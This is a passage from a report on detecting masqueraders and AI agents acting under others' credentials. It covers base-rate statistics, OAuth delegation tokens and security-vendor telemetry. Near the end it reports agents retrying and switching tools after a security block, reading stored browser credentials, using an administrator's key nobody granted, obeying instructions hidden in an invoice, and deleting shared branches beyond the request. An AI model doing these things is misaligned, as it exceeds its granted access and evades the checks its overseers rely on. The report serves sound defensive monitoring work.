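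The classifier given search behaviour flagged every window of malicious activity and 1.1% of the owners' windows. The same type of classifier, given counts of the applications in use, flagged 90.2% of the malicious windows and 42.1% of the owners'. The average AUROC (area under the ROC curve) was 0.98 for search behaviour and 0.63 for application counts. AUROC is the chance that a random malicious window scores as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

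Several versions of this work report different false alarm rates. Ben Salem and Stolfo's *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach* gives 0.1%, and another version of that report gives 1.4%. The 1.1% figure comes from the final version, which the researchers presented at a symposium in September 2011.

The version with the 0.1% rate used 34 owners, 14 masqueraders and ten-second windows. Its result depended heavily on how many processes were running on the computer and how many of them were document editors. Without these two measurements, the detector caught 86.2% of the masqueraders' windows and raised false alarms on 12.6% of the owners'. All the masqueraders had worked on the same file system, while the owners' data came from their own computers, so the process counts may have partly revealed which machine was in use. The final version dropped both measurements,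 but its masqueraders still worked on a separate lab machine, because none of the owners would lend their computers for staged attacks.

The average false alarm rate also hides differences between owners. For two of the 18, the detector caught every malicious window only at a false alarm rate between 11% and 15%. These two owners had contributed less data, particularly about searching.

The search detector's false alarm rate of 1.1% per two-minute window would produce far more alarms than the uniqueness method's 1.4% per block. Eight hours of continuous use contain 240 windows, so an owner would face two or three false alarms a day. Under the uniqueness method, most users in DuMouchel's data would face one every four to 36 working days. The search detector's advantage is that it can respond within minutes.

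The researchers urged the volunteers to hide their activity and penalised those whose activity was discovered. Many volunteers avoided the search tools and looked through folders by hand, some cleared the browser history, and others mixed in harmless activity such as reading a news site. The detector still caught them, which suggests that ordinary caution isn't enough to defeat it. But these volunteers didn't know the owner's profile, so they couldn't copy it. Ben Salem and Stolfo leave deliberate imitation out of their study and call it a far more challenging problem.

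The result also depends on what the masquerader wants. The researchers gave a second group a harmless reason to use the colleague's computer, telling them that their own had broken down and they had an urgent project to finish. These participants explored far less. The researchers didn't test the detector on them, but it would presumably work less well against someone who already knows which file to take.

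### Shell logs from a large company

More recent studies use logs from working systems, and most no longer test whether the right person is typing. Liu and Buford (2023), in *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT*, studied 90 days of Unix sessions at the bank JPMorgan Chase, which after cleaning came to 1.15 million sessions from more than 15,000 users. They considered masquerade detection poorly suited to their purpose, which was to find suspicious commands regardless of who issued them.

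Their system trains DistilBERT, a small language model, to fill in hidden pieces of shell sessions. The model turns each session into a list of numbers. Four standard outlier detectors measure how far that list is from the rest, and the system averages their scores. It compares each session with those of the whole company, so an action that is strange for a payroll clerk but routine for an administrator may not stand out.

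A high score didn't always mean something was wrong. Long sessions tended to score higher because they contained more complicated work. One high-scoring session ran a script called `diskwipe.sh` on a group of machines, which would be alarming if an attacker had run it, but Liu and Buford describe it as clearing disks before an installation. In another, someone used a plaintext password to upload an archive called `server_support.tar.gz` to an outside server. That could be data theft or a routine request for technical support, and the commands alone don't show which. The researchers also found significant cases that the bank's existing scripts had missed, and they recommend using the scores to decide which sessions an expert should read first.

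They had no confirmed attacks to measure a detection rate on. For a second experiment, they labelled a session abnormal if it contained at least three different words from a list of commands and file names that attackers often use, such as `wget`, `sudo` and `whoami`. Sessions with none of these words counted as normal. They left out the 335,322 sessions in between, about 29% of the total.

After training on 2,048 examples of each kind, their best model found 98.9% of the abnormal test sessions, and 79.3% of its alarms were correct. With 16 examples of each kind, it found 82.9%, but only 15.7% of its alarms were correct. These figures measure how well the model learned the researchers' keyword rule, which a simple text search could apply without error, and don't show how many intruders it would catch. The researchers also left out the ambiguous sessions, which made the task easier.

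Security companies have had similar trouble with anomaly detection. *DefendCLI* (2025), a paper about tracing attacks through command lines, describes monitoring products that flag an overwhelming number of anomalies. Many may be real departures from normal activity, but they don't give an analyst clear evidence of an intrusion.

At the Black Hat security conference in 2025, researchers from the security company Sophos warned of "potentially catastrophic false-positive rates" from anomaly detection without labelled examples. They now use it to select unusual command lines rather than to find malicious ones. A large language model labels the selected lines, which then help to train a separate classifier. Even the harmless ones are useful, because they give the classifier a wider range of normal activity to learn from.

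## Why do rare attacks make most alarms false?

When harmless blocks far outnumber malicious ones, a detector can catch most attacks and flag only a small share of harmless blocks, yet still raise more false alarms than true ones. Its precision therefore depends on how rare attacks are at a given site, as well as on the detector itself.

### The formula for precision

Suppose a detector scores N units. Let p be the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. There are pN bad units, and a share D of them raise an alarm, which makes pDN real alarms. The other (1 − p)N units are harmless and produce (1 − p)FN false alarms. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms cancels N:

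```
precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)
```

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability. Researchers can measure how often an attack raises an alarm, but a security officer looking at an alarm needs to know the probability that an attack caused it. In the earlier example of 1,000 blocks, p was 0.02, D was 0.7 and F was 0.05, so the formula gives 0.014/(0.014 + 0.049), or 22%.

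Dividing real alarms by false ones separates the site's influence from the detector's:

```
real alarms / false alarms = p/(1 − p) × D/F
```

The odds that an alarm is real equal p/(1 − p) times D/F. The ratio of bad units to harmless ones, p/(1 − p), depends on the site. D/F depends on the detector and is how many times likelier a bad unit is to raise an alarm than a harmless one. If one unit in 10,000 is bad, D/F has to be about 10,000 for even half the alarms to be real.

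The ROC curve and the area under it do not show this effect, because the curve plots D against F, and neither depends on p. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 whose precision was 7.6% when 2% of the traces were attacks.

People tend to overlook p when they judge such cases intuitively, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill.

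### Axelsson's installation

Axelsson applied the formula to an imaginary site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed the site logs 1,000,000 audit records and faces two attempted intrusions a day. From an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in Unix logs, he estimated that each intrusion affects ten records. That makes 20 affected records in a million, so p = 0.00002.

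| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 66% |
| 0.00001 | 70% | 58% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 2% |

Axelsson treated ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. A false alarm rate of 0.00001 then means one false alarm a day, compared with at most two real alarms, and a rate of 0.001 means 100 false alarms. Missing nearly a third of the intrusions lowers precision by only eight percentage points, while raising the false alarm rate a hundredfold makes almost every alarm false. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

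He called his probabilities subjective, and his figure of two intrusions a day may be far too high for masquerades. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied the security team at a US supercomputing centre with thousands of servers and more than 17,000 active users. Over about four years, the centre's network monitor raised 115 million alerts, and the centre recorded 11 successful attacks, or about one every four months. Failed attempts accounted for at least 27% of the alerts. But an attacker who fails to guess a password never runs a command on the account, so a masquerade detector can catch only successful break-ins.

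### How many false alarms will people tolerate?

Axelsson also assumed that the site's one security officer, who has other duties, would stop trusting the detector if about half its alarms were false. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. He took these to show that most operators would have lost all faith in the device by that point. Axelsson thought that if precision was low, the officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms, even if he had time to investigate them all.

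*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested part of this by asking volunteers recruited through a university to judge 50 alarms about users who seemed to have logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half the alarms were false for one group of 25 people, and 86% were false for another group of 26. The median participant in each group flagged about 85% of the real attacks for further investigation, so the extra false alarms didn't make people noticeably worse at spotting attacks, but the group that saw more of them took about 40% longer.

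In the group with more false alarms, only a third of the alarms the median participant referred were real attacks, against 80% in the other group. Much of that gap is probably the base-rate effect again, because both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly, but the first had only seven real attacks to find and the second had 25. The session took less than an hour, so it couldn't test the effect of months of false alarms. Layman and Roden also cite an experiment with phishing emails in which detection did get worse, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

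Interviews with professionals suggest that 50% isn't a breaking point either. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people who worked in security operations centres. The interviewees attributed most of their false positives to "benign triggers", alarms that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation. An example is an alarm about an outdated version of Java that the organisation needs for an old system. An earlier interview study they cite found that practitioners didn't consider false positives a significant problem. But these people were mostly judging tools that match rules. An officer can look up a rule and decide to ignore it in future, whereas a high masquerade score shows only that a block was unusual for its owner.

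### The uniqueness detector with fewer masqueraders

For the uniqueness method in the 2001 experiment by Schonlau and colleagues (D = 39.4%, F = 1.4% and p = 4.74%), the formula gives a precision of 58%, or roughly 93 real alarms and 67 false ones. A security officer might find that useful, but the researchers set the base rate, p, when they designed the experiment.

In the next table, the detector stays the same while masqueraders become rarer. The last two columns show the results if the detector caught every masquerader, or if it raised a tenth as many false alarms.

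| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per real one | Precision if D = 100% | Precision if F = 0.14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.74% | 58% | 0.7 | 78% | 93% |
| 1% | 22% | 3.5 | 42% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 36 | 6.7% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 355 | 0.7% | 2.7% |

A base rate of 0.01%, or one bad block in 10,000, is not especially low. A site with 50 users who each issue 1,000 commands a day would produce 500 blocks of 100 commands daily. At this base rate, it would have one five-block masquerade every 100 working days. In that time the uniqueness method would raise about 700 false alarms, or seven a day, and two real ones.

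Perfect detection would raise precision by a factor of only about 2.5 at most, because the detection rate D can only rise from 39.4% to 100%. The false-alarm rate F can fall by a much larger factor, and when attacks are rare, each tenfold cut in F makes precision nearly ten times higher.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes classifiers that look for malicious command lines. The developers looked for false positives so that they could adjust their models, and found far more than they had expected. They later traced the excess to the base rate.

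### What higher precision costs

The simplest way to cut false alarms is to raise the alarm threshold. For the best methods in the 2001 experiment, going from 5% false alarms to 1% this way meant missing about 70% of bad blocks instead of 30%. With one bad block in 10,000, precision improves only from 0.14% to 0.3%. Lowering the threshold again to catch more masqueraders adds about 1,000 false alarms for each extra bad block caught. The command-line classifier's developers preferred to accept more false alarms rather than risk missing real attacks, which is sensible only if there are enough analysts to sift through the alarms.

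An operator who insists on both good detection and high precision needs an extremely low false alarm rate. Solving the formula for F, with P as the target precision, gives:

```
F = p/(1 − p) × D × (1 − P)/P
```

If one unit in 100,000 is an attack (p = 0.00001) and the detector catches 70% of attacks (D = 0.7), 90% precision requires a false-alarm rate F of about 0.0000008, or one false alarm in 1.3 million harmless units. The uniqueness method's false-alarm rate was about 18,000 times that. Accepting 50% precision would allow F to be only nine times as high.

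Axelsson compared published detectors with his own, milder requirement of one false alarm in 100,000 events. All the anomaly detectors in one of his sources had false alarm rates at least ten times higher than that. A few other systems came close, including the best signature detector in a US government evaluation and a system that modelled programs' system calls, but he doubted how far those results would carry over to real sites. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that false alarm rates had fallen at most tenfold in nearly twenty years, while data volumes had grown by considerably more.

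A false alarm rate this low is also hard to verify. Suppose a test on n independent harmless blocks produces no false alarms. The chance of that result is (1 − F)^n, which drops to 5% when F is about 3/n, so the test only rules out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 2001 experiment had about 4,763 clean blocks, so even zero false alarms would only have shown that F was below about 0.06%. With one bad block in 10,000 and the uniqueness method's detection rate, precision could still be as low as 6%.

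Showing that F is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 clean blocks without a false alarm. The site with 50 users would need more than two years to produce that many, and about 30 years to produce enough to verify an F of 0.0000008. These estimates are optimistic because a user's false alarms tend to come in long runs, so the blocks aren't independent and the same number of them provides less evidence. The site would also have to know that no masquerader had typed any of the blocks. Users' habits would change over two years too, so F might be different by the end of the test.

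### What counts as one unit

The meaning of a false alarm rate depends on what it is a percentage of. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, criticised a US evaluation programme on this point. Its sponsor, the defence research agency DARPA, had set a goal of 0.1% for false alarms, and McHugh replied that it was up to DARPA to specify "0.1% of what". He argued that the proper unit is the information on which the detector bases each decision. The unit is a packet for a program that checks network packets one at a time, and a block of 100 commands for a masquerade detector that scores 100 commands together.

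Detectors that judge very small units, such as single packets, raise a very large number of alarms. Erbacher considers a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37% of the packets raise a false alarm, that is about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher notes that detectors judging whole network sessions have less of a problem with false alarms.

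Choosing a different unit can also change the rates without changing the alarms the officer receives. In one of McHugh's examples, a detector makes a million decisions, 20 of them about real intrusions. It catches all 20 and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so it raises about 1,000 false alarms. If a filter first removes 900,000 obviously harmless units that would never have raised an alarm, the base rate and the false alarm rate both rise tenfold, to 0.02% and 1%. The officer still gets 20 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

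A filter helps only if it removes units that would have raised false alarms. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests doing this in impersonation defense by running checks only at high-value decision points, such as before a large money transfer.

Pooling commands into larger units can also raise the base rate, by an amount that depends on the length of the attack. The next table is for the same 50-user site and assumes 250 working days and one attack a year. It also assumes that each user has two sessions a day and that each attack falls within as few units as possible.

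| Unit | Units in a year | Base rate, attack of 10 commands | Base rate, attack of 500 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 12,500,000 | 0.00008% | 0.004% |
| Block of 100 commands | 125,000 | 0.0008% | 0.004% |
| Session of 500 commands | 25,000 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| One user's day | 12,500 | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Classifying whole days instead of single commands raises the base rate a hundredfold for the short attack. But the attacker's ten commands are then mixed with about 1,000 of the owner's, so the detection rate would probably fall. For the long attack, the base rate hardly changes, because grouping commands into days reduces the number of malicious units almost as much as the number of harmless ones.

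Some evaluations avoid choosing a unit by reporting false alarms per day. This is useful for planning an officer's workload, but McHugh objects that the figure depends on how fast the data arrives as well as how good the detector is. Someone could produce any rate they liked by changing the timestamps on a test recording.

### Masqueraders who leave many records

Axelsson conceded that his scenario may not fit detectors that try to tell one user from another. A masquerader might work in an account for hours and leave far more than ten records. He still thought the scenario useful for more immediate attacks, often over a network, in which nobody can observe the intruder for long.

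Precision rises sharply when each intruder leaves more records, with everything else unchanged. If each of the two daily intruders at a site leaves 500 records instead of 10, the base rate rises from 0.00002 to 0.001. With a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 0.001, precision then rises from 1.4% to 41%.

But that calculation assumes a false alarm rate one-fourteenth of the uniqueness method's. With that method's actual rates, precision would be 2.7%. The calculation also assumes two masquerades every day among about two dozen users. If there were one every 20 working days, the base rate would be 0.000025, almost exactly the figure Axelsson started with.

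A long masquerade also gives the detector more chances to catch it. In the 2001 experiment, most methods caught 40–50% of intrusions over ten blocks, up from 15–30% over one. But the detector also has more chances to raise a false alarm on the owner's harmless work. At the 1% false alarm rate per block used for those figures, 9.6% of harmless ten-block stretches would contain at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent. D/F would then fall from 15–30 for a single block to about 4 or 5 for the whole stretch.

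False alarms tend to come in runs, so fewer stretches of commands contain a false alarm, and an officer who finds that the owner has started a new project can dismiss the whole run at once. But the runs also make it less effective to wait for two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, waiting would cut the uniqueness method's false alarm rate from 1.4% to about 0.02%, but the reduction is smaller when they come in runs. Waiting also gives the masquerader more time, and half of the masquerades in the experiment were over within four blocks.

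At the site with 50 users and one five-block masquerade a year, a detector that caught 70% of bad blocks would raise three or four real alarms a year, all about the same intruder. For half of its alarms to be real, it could raise only three or four false ones that year, whereas the uniqueness method would raise about 1,750.

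## What does the log show when an agent works under someone else's credentials?

A log records the account or key used for each action, and an agent often shares both with a person. The name in the entry depends on how the agent got its authority.

### Whose name goes in the log

Suppose a programmer, Alice, starts a coding agent from a terminal. The operating system runs the agent's harness as a process (a running program) under her user ID. To run `grep` for the agent, the harness starts a shell, and the shell starts `grep`. Each process inherits the user ID of the process that started it, so the log entry for `grep` carries Alice's name, just as if she had typed the command. NIST warns that this arrangement undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who took an action.

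Alice's session may also hold keys to other services. Programmers often keep an API key, a secret string that a program sends to a web service with each request, in an environment variable. Environment variables are named values that a process passes to any process it starts, so the agent's commands get the key too. If the agent uses the key to upload a file to cloud storage, Alice's computer records that her account ran an upload program, and the storage company records a request from the account that owns the key, which could be Alice's or her whole team's.

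An API key doesn't prove identity, as NIST points out, because anyone who has it can call the service. A thief who copies the key and uses it from another machine leaves no record in Alice's shell log. To catch the thief, a masquerade detector would have to build its profile from the storage company's request log.

OAuth, a standard for letting software act for a person without the person's password, replaces the permanent key with an access token. Alice approves the access, and an authorization server issues a token that can expire and can permit only certain actions. The service that receives the token can record Alice as the user and the application that obtained it. But the application's name may not identify the agent, because several agents may work behind one registered application (McGuinness, 2026, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*).

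An administrator can instead give the agent a service account, an account for software. The log then contains the agent's own name, and a detector can build a profile from the agent's commands alone. But if ten people can give that agent work, its name doesn't show which of them asked for a particular action. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates it.

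| Source of authority | Name in the log | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's shell session | Alice | Whether Alice or the agent ran the command |
| Key in the environment | The key's owner | Who or what was using the key |
| Ordinary access token | Alice, perhaps with an application | Which agent was behind the application |
| Service account | The agent | Who asked for the work |

One task can involve several credentials. An agent might run tests in Alice's session, publish the code with a team key and announce it with an access token. The session and the token would leave entries under Alice's name in two logs, and the key would leave entries under the team's name in a third. NIST also warns that an agent may come across orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. The log would then name someone with no connection to the task.

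### Tokens that name two parties

An OAuth extension can put both the person and the agent in one token. This extension, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program exchanges the tokens it holds for a new one.

Suppose Alice asks an agent to file her expenses. The agent's software sends the authorization server a token that represents Alice and another that represents the agent, and says that it wants to use the company's accounting service. The server checks both tokens and issues a new one for that service. Leaving out details such as the expiry time, the new token could take either of these forms:

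```
Impersonation:   { "sub": "alice@example.com" }

Delegation:      { "sub": "alice@example.com",
                   "act": { "sub": "expenses-agent" } }
```

The `sub` field (for "subject") names the person represented, and `act` (for "actor") names the party acting. The accounting service cannot distinguish the agent from Alice when it receives the impersonation token, but with the delegation token it can log that `expenses-agent` filed the claim for Alice.

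If the agent's software sends only Alice's token, impersonation is the only possible result. Even if it also sends the agent's own token, Jones and colleagues let the authorization server's policy determine whether the new token names both parties. A company can therefore follow the standard and still have logs that mention only Alice.

The standard also covers longer chains. If the accounting service exchanges the token for one that it can use with a payment service, the new token lists the accounting service as the current actor and the agent, one level down, as an earlier actor. The payment service must base its access decisions only on Alice and the current actor. If it logs only what it needs for those decisions, the agent won't appear in its log.

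Token exchange would help most with monitoring requests to web services. It helps little with the command logs that masquerade detectors were designed for, because an agent that runs `grep` in Alice's shell doesn't present a token. A correct `act` field also doesn't show that the agent is still doing what Alice asked, since a hijacked agent presents the same token as before.

### Standards work in 2026

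NIST spent much of 2026 collecting views on how to identify agents. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to apply existing standards to agents inside organisations. They want access systems to distinguish agents from people and logs to tie each action to the agent that took it. The paper leaves several questions open, including how to bind an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation. It also excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

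The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a description of a November conference session, still calls the demonstration project "planned". The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body that develops login standards, told NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing.

More detailed proposals are in circulation at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the token exchange standard. They are Internet-Drafts, working documents that lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them:

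- McGuinness found that systems represent the actor inconsistently, so companies have to invent their own conventions. The draft would require every `act` field to state which organisation's naming scheme the actor's name belongs to, and recommends a label for the type of actor, such as an AI agent.
- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, address chains of several actors. RFC 8693 allows such chains but has no common rules for preserving and checking them from one exchange to the next.
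- Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combines several OAuth extensions, including one for evidence that the user consented.
- Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed naming the agent in the original request for authorisation. Their draft expired in February 2026.

An organisation can already issue tokens that name both the agent and the user it acts for, as long as it controls the authorization server and the services that read the tokens. This is harder across organisations, and consumer services have the least control. NIST notes that these services may struggle to tell an agent from a human when customers give agents their passwords.

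### When a person and an agent share a profile

For now, many agents work in a user's own session, so a masquerade detector would receive the user's and the agent's commands as a single stream. Suppose Alice issues 100 commands a day and her agent issues 1,900 under the same account. The agent then supplies 95% of the commands in the account's profile. A training history of 5,000 commands fills up in two and a half days and contains only about 250 of Alice's own.

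The effect on a naive Bayes detector depends on whether Alice's colleagues use agents too. In this hypothetical example, `vi` makes up 20% of Alice's own commands, 10% of her colleagues' and none of the agent's, because the agent edits files in another way. The search command `grep` makes up 2% of Alice's commands, 10% of her colleagues' and 20% of the agent's. The table below shows how much one use of each command adds to the score. As before, a positive number is evidence that someone other than the owner is at work.

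| Command | Nobody has an agent | Only Alice has one | Everyone has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| `vi` | −0.69 | +2.30 | −0.69 |
| `grep` | +1.61 | −0.65 | +0.02 |

When only Alice has an agent, `vi` falls from 20% of her account's commands to 1%, so her own use of `vi` now counts as evidence that someone else is using the account. An intruder who repeatedly runs `grep` to find valuable files looks more like the account's owner than a colleague does, because the agent searches constantly.

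When everyone runs the same kind of agent at the same rate, `vi` becomes useful again because the agents dilute it equally in every account. But `grep` now provides almost no information, because the agents' searches swamp the difference between Alice, who rarely searched, and her colleagues, who often did. A human intruder can therefore use any command that agents use heavily without attracting much attention.

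Mixing also dilutes the intruder's commands in the blocks that the detector scores. Suppose an intruder takes Alice's place for a day and types 100 commands while the agent works. If the two streams mix evenly, each block of 100 contains about five of the intruder's commands. Under the uniqueness method, five uses of commands that nobody has ever run add 0.05 to a block's score. The threshold in the 2001 experiment was 0.2319, so if the agent's commands are neutral, the intruder could type only such commands all day without raising an alarm.

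If the agent is idle while the intruder types, the intruder's commands fill a whole block and may well stand out, but so may Alice's when she types alone. Her 100 commands would make up one block in 20, so if the detector flagged that block every day, the false alarm rate would be 5% from her work alone.

Updating the profile doesn't fix this. In DuMouchel's scheme, old counts lose half their weight every 5,000 commands. Alice would take 50 working days to run that many on her own, but she and the agent together take two and a half. If she goes away for five days and leaves the agent running, her old commands lose nearly three-quarters of their weight before she gets back.

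### Separating the streams by process ancestry

The operating system knows which process started each new one. Following these links backwards gives a command's ancestry, which can show whether it came from a person's shell or from an agent's:

```
Alice:       terminal → shell → grep
Her agent:   terminal → shell → harness → shell → grep
```

A monitoring program can assign every command descended from the harness to the agent and the rest to Alice, then keep a separate profile for the agent and for Alice. The accounting entries in the 2001 experiment wouldn't have been enough, because they listed the account and the terminal but not the parent process. Modern security software often records the parent process. One activity tree in Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) traces a command in PowerShell, a Windows shell, back through one other program to a browser tool that Claude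 Code had started.

Separating the human and agent streams would also reduce false alarms in a search for human intruders. Fifty users like Alice and their agents would produce 250,000 mixed blocks in a year of 250 working days. At the uniqueness method's false alarm rate of 1.4%, about 3,500 of those blocks would raise false alarms. The human streams alone would produce 12,500 blocks and about 175 false alarms. Someone would still have to monitor the agents, but could use a different detector for them.

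Process ancestry fails to link an action to the agent when work passes between processes that have no parent-child link. An agent may schedule a job that the system's scheduler starts later. It may use a program that is already running, such as a database server. It may log in to another computer, where the ancestry begins again with the login service. Sophos describes a case in which its software blocked the coding agent Cursor from putting a script in the Windows startup folder. Otherwise, Windows would have run the script at the next login, outside Cursor's process tree.

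Some of an agent's actions may not appear as commands. If the harness reads or edits a file with its own code, it doesn't start a new process, so a process log has no entry for the action. The agent may also change a build script that Alice later runs. The commands the agent wrote would then go into Alice's profile.

Ancestry also shows only which program launched a command, not who decided to run it. If an intruder at Alice's keyboard types a request to her agent instead of typing commands, or an attacker hijacks the agent from outside, the resulting commands will have the agent's normal ancestry.

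### A week of alarms from coding agents

Sophos' data shows how existing security software can respond to AI agents. The company examined seven days of June 2026 records from its Windows product and counted the rules triggered by activity "downstream of AI agents". It sorted the rules by the categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Some rules block an action, while others silently record it for later analysis.

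| Category | Share of blocking-rule hits | Share of silent-rule hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | under 10% |
| Execution | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion | under 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control | under 4.1% | 34.0% |

Credential access means getting at stored passwords and similar secrets. Execution means running code in ways that attackers favour. Command and control means an attacker's communication with a machine they have broken into. However, the silent rules in that last category can also match an agent's ordinary network calls.

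Much of the activity Sophos describes has an innocent explanation. The rule that produced the most credential-access hits (42.6%) detects programs that decrypt secrets stored by a browser. A popular add-on for coding agents does this to automate a browser session, which Sophos considers "almost certainly benign". Agents also ran little-known programs that the software flagged because few other customers had them. An old rule for disguised PowerShell commands fired because agents format text in a similar way, and Sophos has since adjusted the rule.

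In another case, OpenAI's Codex was trying to download Python from its official website. It used a Windows utility that attackers often misuse for downloads, and the security software blocked the attempt. Codex tried again a second later with a small change. About ten minutes after that, it tried several more variations, then switched to a different utility, which the software also blocked. Sophos notes that switching methods after a failure was once a sign of a live attacker rather than a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

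Other cases were less clear. One agent, running in a mode that skips requests for the user's permission, shut down browser processes and ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials. Sophos judged that this activity would be enough for an analyst to call the customer. In another case, Sophos couldn't establish the purpose of Cursor's startup script.

The 56.2% is a share of hits, not a false alarm rate, and Sophos doesn't report how many machines ran agents without setting off any rule. The percentages would be the same whether one machine in ten had a hit or one in 10,000. Sophos also counted each machine once, however often the rule fired on it, so the shares don't show how many alarms an analyst would have to read. Sophos didn't classify every hit as harmless or malicious.

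These rules are signatures, so the data doesn't directly show how a user profile would perform. A rule against decrypting browser secrets fires every time it happens, whereas a profile of an agent that does this every day would eventually classify it as normal. That would remove a source of false alarms, but the profile would also miss a thief who used the agent to steal passwords in the same way. Sophos faces a similar choice with its rules. It expects to relax some for agents it recognises and keep others, because an action can be risky whoever takes it.

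Sophos calls its analysis a first pass. It says agents do not yet affect its rules much but the trend is clear, although a single week of data can't show a trend. The Hacker News (2026) describes the figures as a narrow window on one vendor's customers, and comparable counts from other security companies are hard to find.

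## Who is the masquerader when the agent is authorised, and how often does it happen?

An authorised agent's account can go wrong in at least five ways, and in some of them the agent itself is still the one using it. Suppose a company gives an agent a service account for paying suppliers' invoices:

- An outsider steals the agent's key and uses it from another computer to pay himself.
- A supplier's invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to pay a different bank account, and the agent obeys.
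- The agent can't open a folder it needs, so it finds an administrator's key and uses that. Nobody told it to.
- The firm that supplies the model secretly replaces it with a cheaper one.
- A clerk who isn't allowed to make payments makes one through the agent's account.

The table shows what changes in each case. The actor is whoever or whatever chooses the commands, and an identity profile is one that a detector uses to judge whether the usual actor is choosing them.

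| Case | New actor? | New goal? | Could an identity profile reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it covers the log where the thief's actions appear |
| Hijacked agent | No | Yes | Not as a change of identity |
| Overreach | No | No | Not as a change of identity |
| Swapped model | Yes | No | Yes, if the two models behave differently enough |
| Person types commands in the agent's account | Yes | Usually | Yes |
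| Person gives the agent orders | No | Usually | Not as a change of identity |

Someone who uses an agent's stolen credential is the kind of masquerader that earlier research studied. Unlike a human account owner, though, the agent can be copied, because anyone can rent the model that the company uses and run it in the same harness. The thief's commands might then differ from the agent's only in their purpose.

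The clerk has two rows because he can make the payment in two ways. If he logs in to the agent's account and types the commands himself, a person has replaced a model, and a profile has a good chance of revealing the change. If he asks the agent to pay, the agent chooses the commands as usual. *Agents of Chaos* includes case studies of agents that followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, and of people posing as an owner. In these cases, a record of who made each request would be more useful than a profile of commands.

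If the model behind an agent is secretly swapped, the agent's habits may change. Suppliers' open upgrades can change them too, and a profile of those habits can't be used to tell the two apart. An alarm would correctly indicate a new actor, but it wouldn't show that the actor had done any harm.

### When the usual actor does the damage

Masquerade detection treats behaviour unlike the account owner's as a sign of misuse. This is reasonable on a personal account, because usually only the owner is allowed to use it. The reasoning fails for hijacking and overreach by an AI agent, because the same model does both the authorised work and the harm, in the same harness and with the same credential.

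A profile may still flag a hijacked agent if the attacker's goal requires commands that the agent rarely runs. An agent that pays invoices would look odd if it began compressing and uploading folders. But if hidden text changes only a bank account number, the agent runs the same commands as it would for any other invoice. New work from the company may also change the agent's commands as much as a hijacking would.

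Overreach is harder still to detect this way, because the agent is pursuing the goal it was given. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting where a language-model classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. It lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: the agent may be overeager, misjudge what an action will affect, be hijacked by planted instructions, or be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. None of the four involves a change of actor. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeagerness and honest mistakes, and wrote that it did not currently see misaligned goals in practice.

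In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared remote copy, though the user may have meant only those on his own machine. The same command would have been fine if he had asked for it, so the evidence of overreach is in his request, which a profile of commands doesn't include.

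### A database deleted in nine seconds

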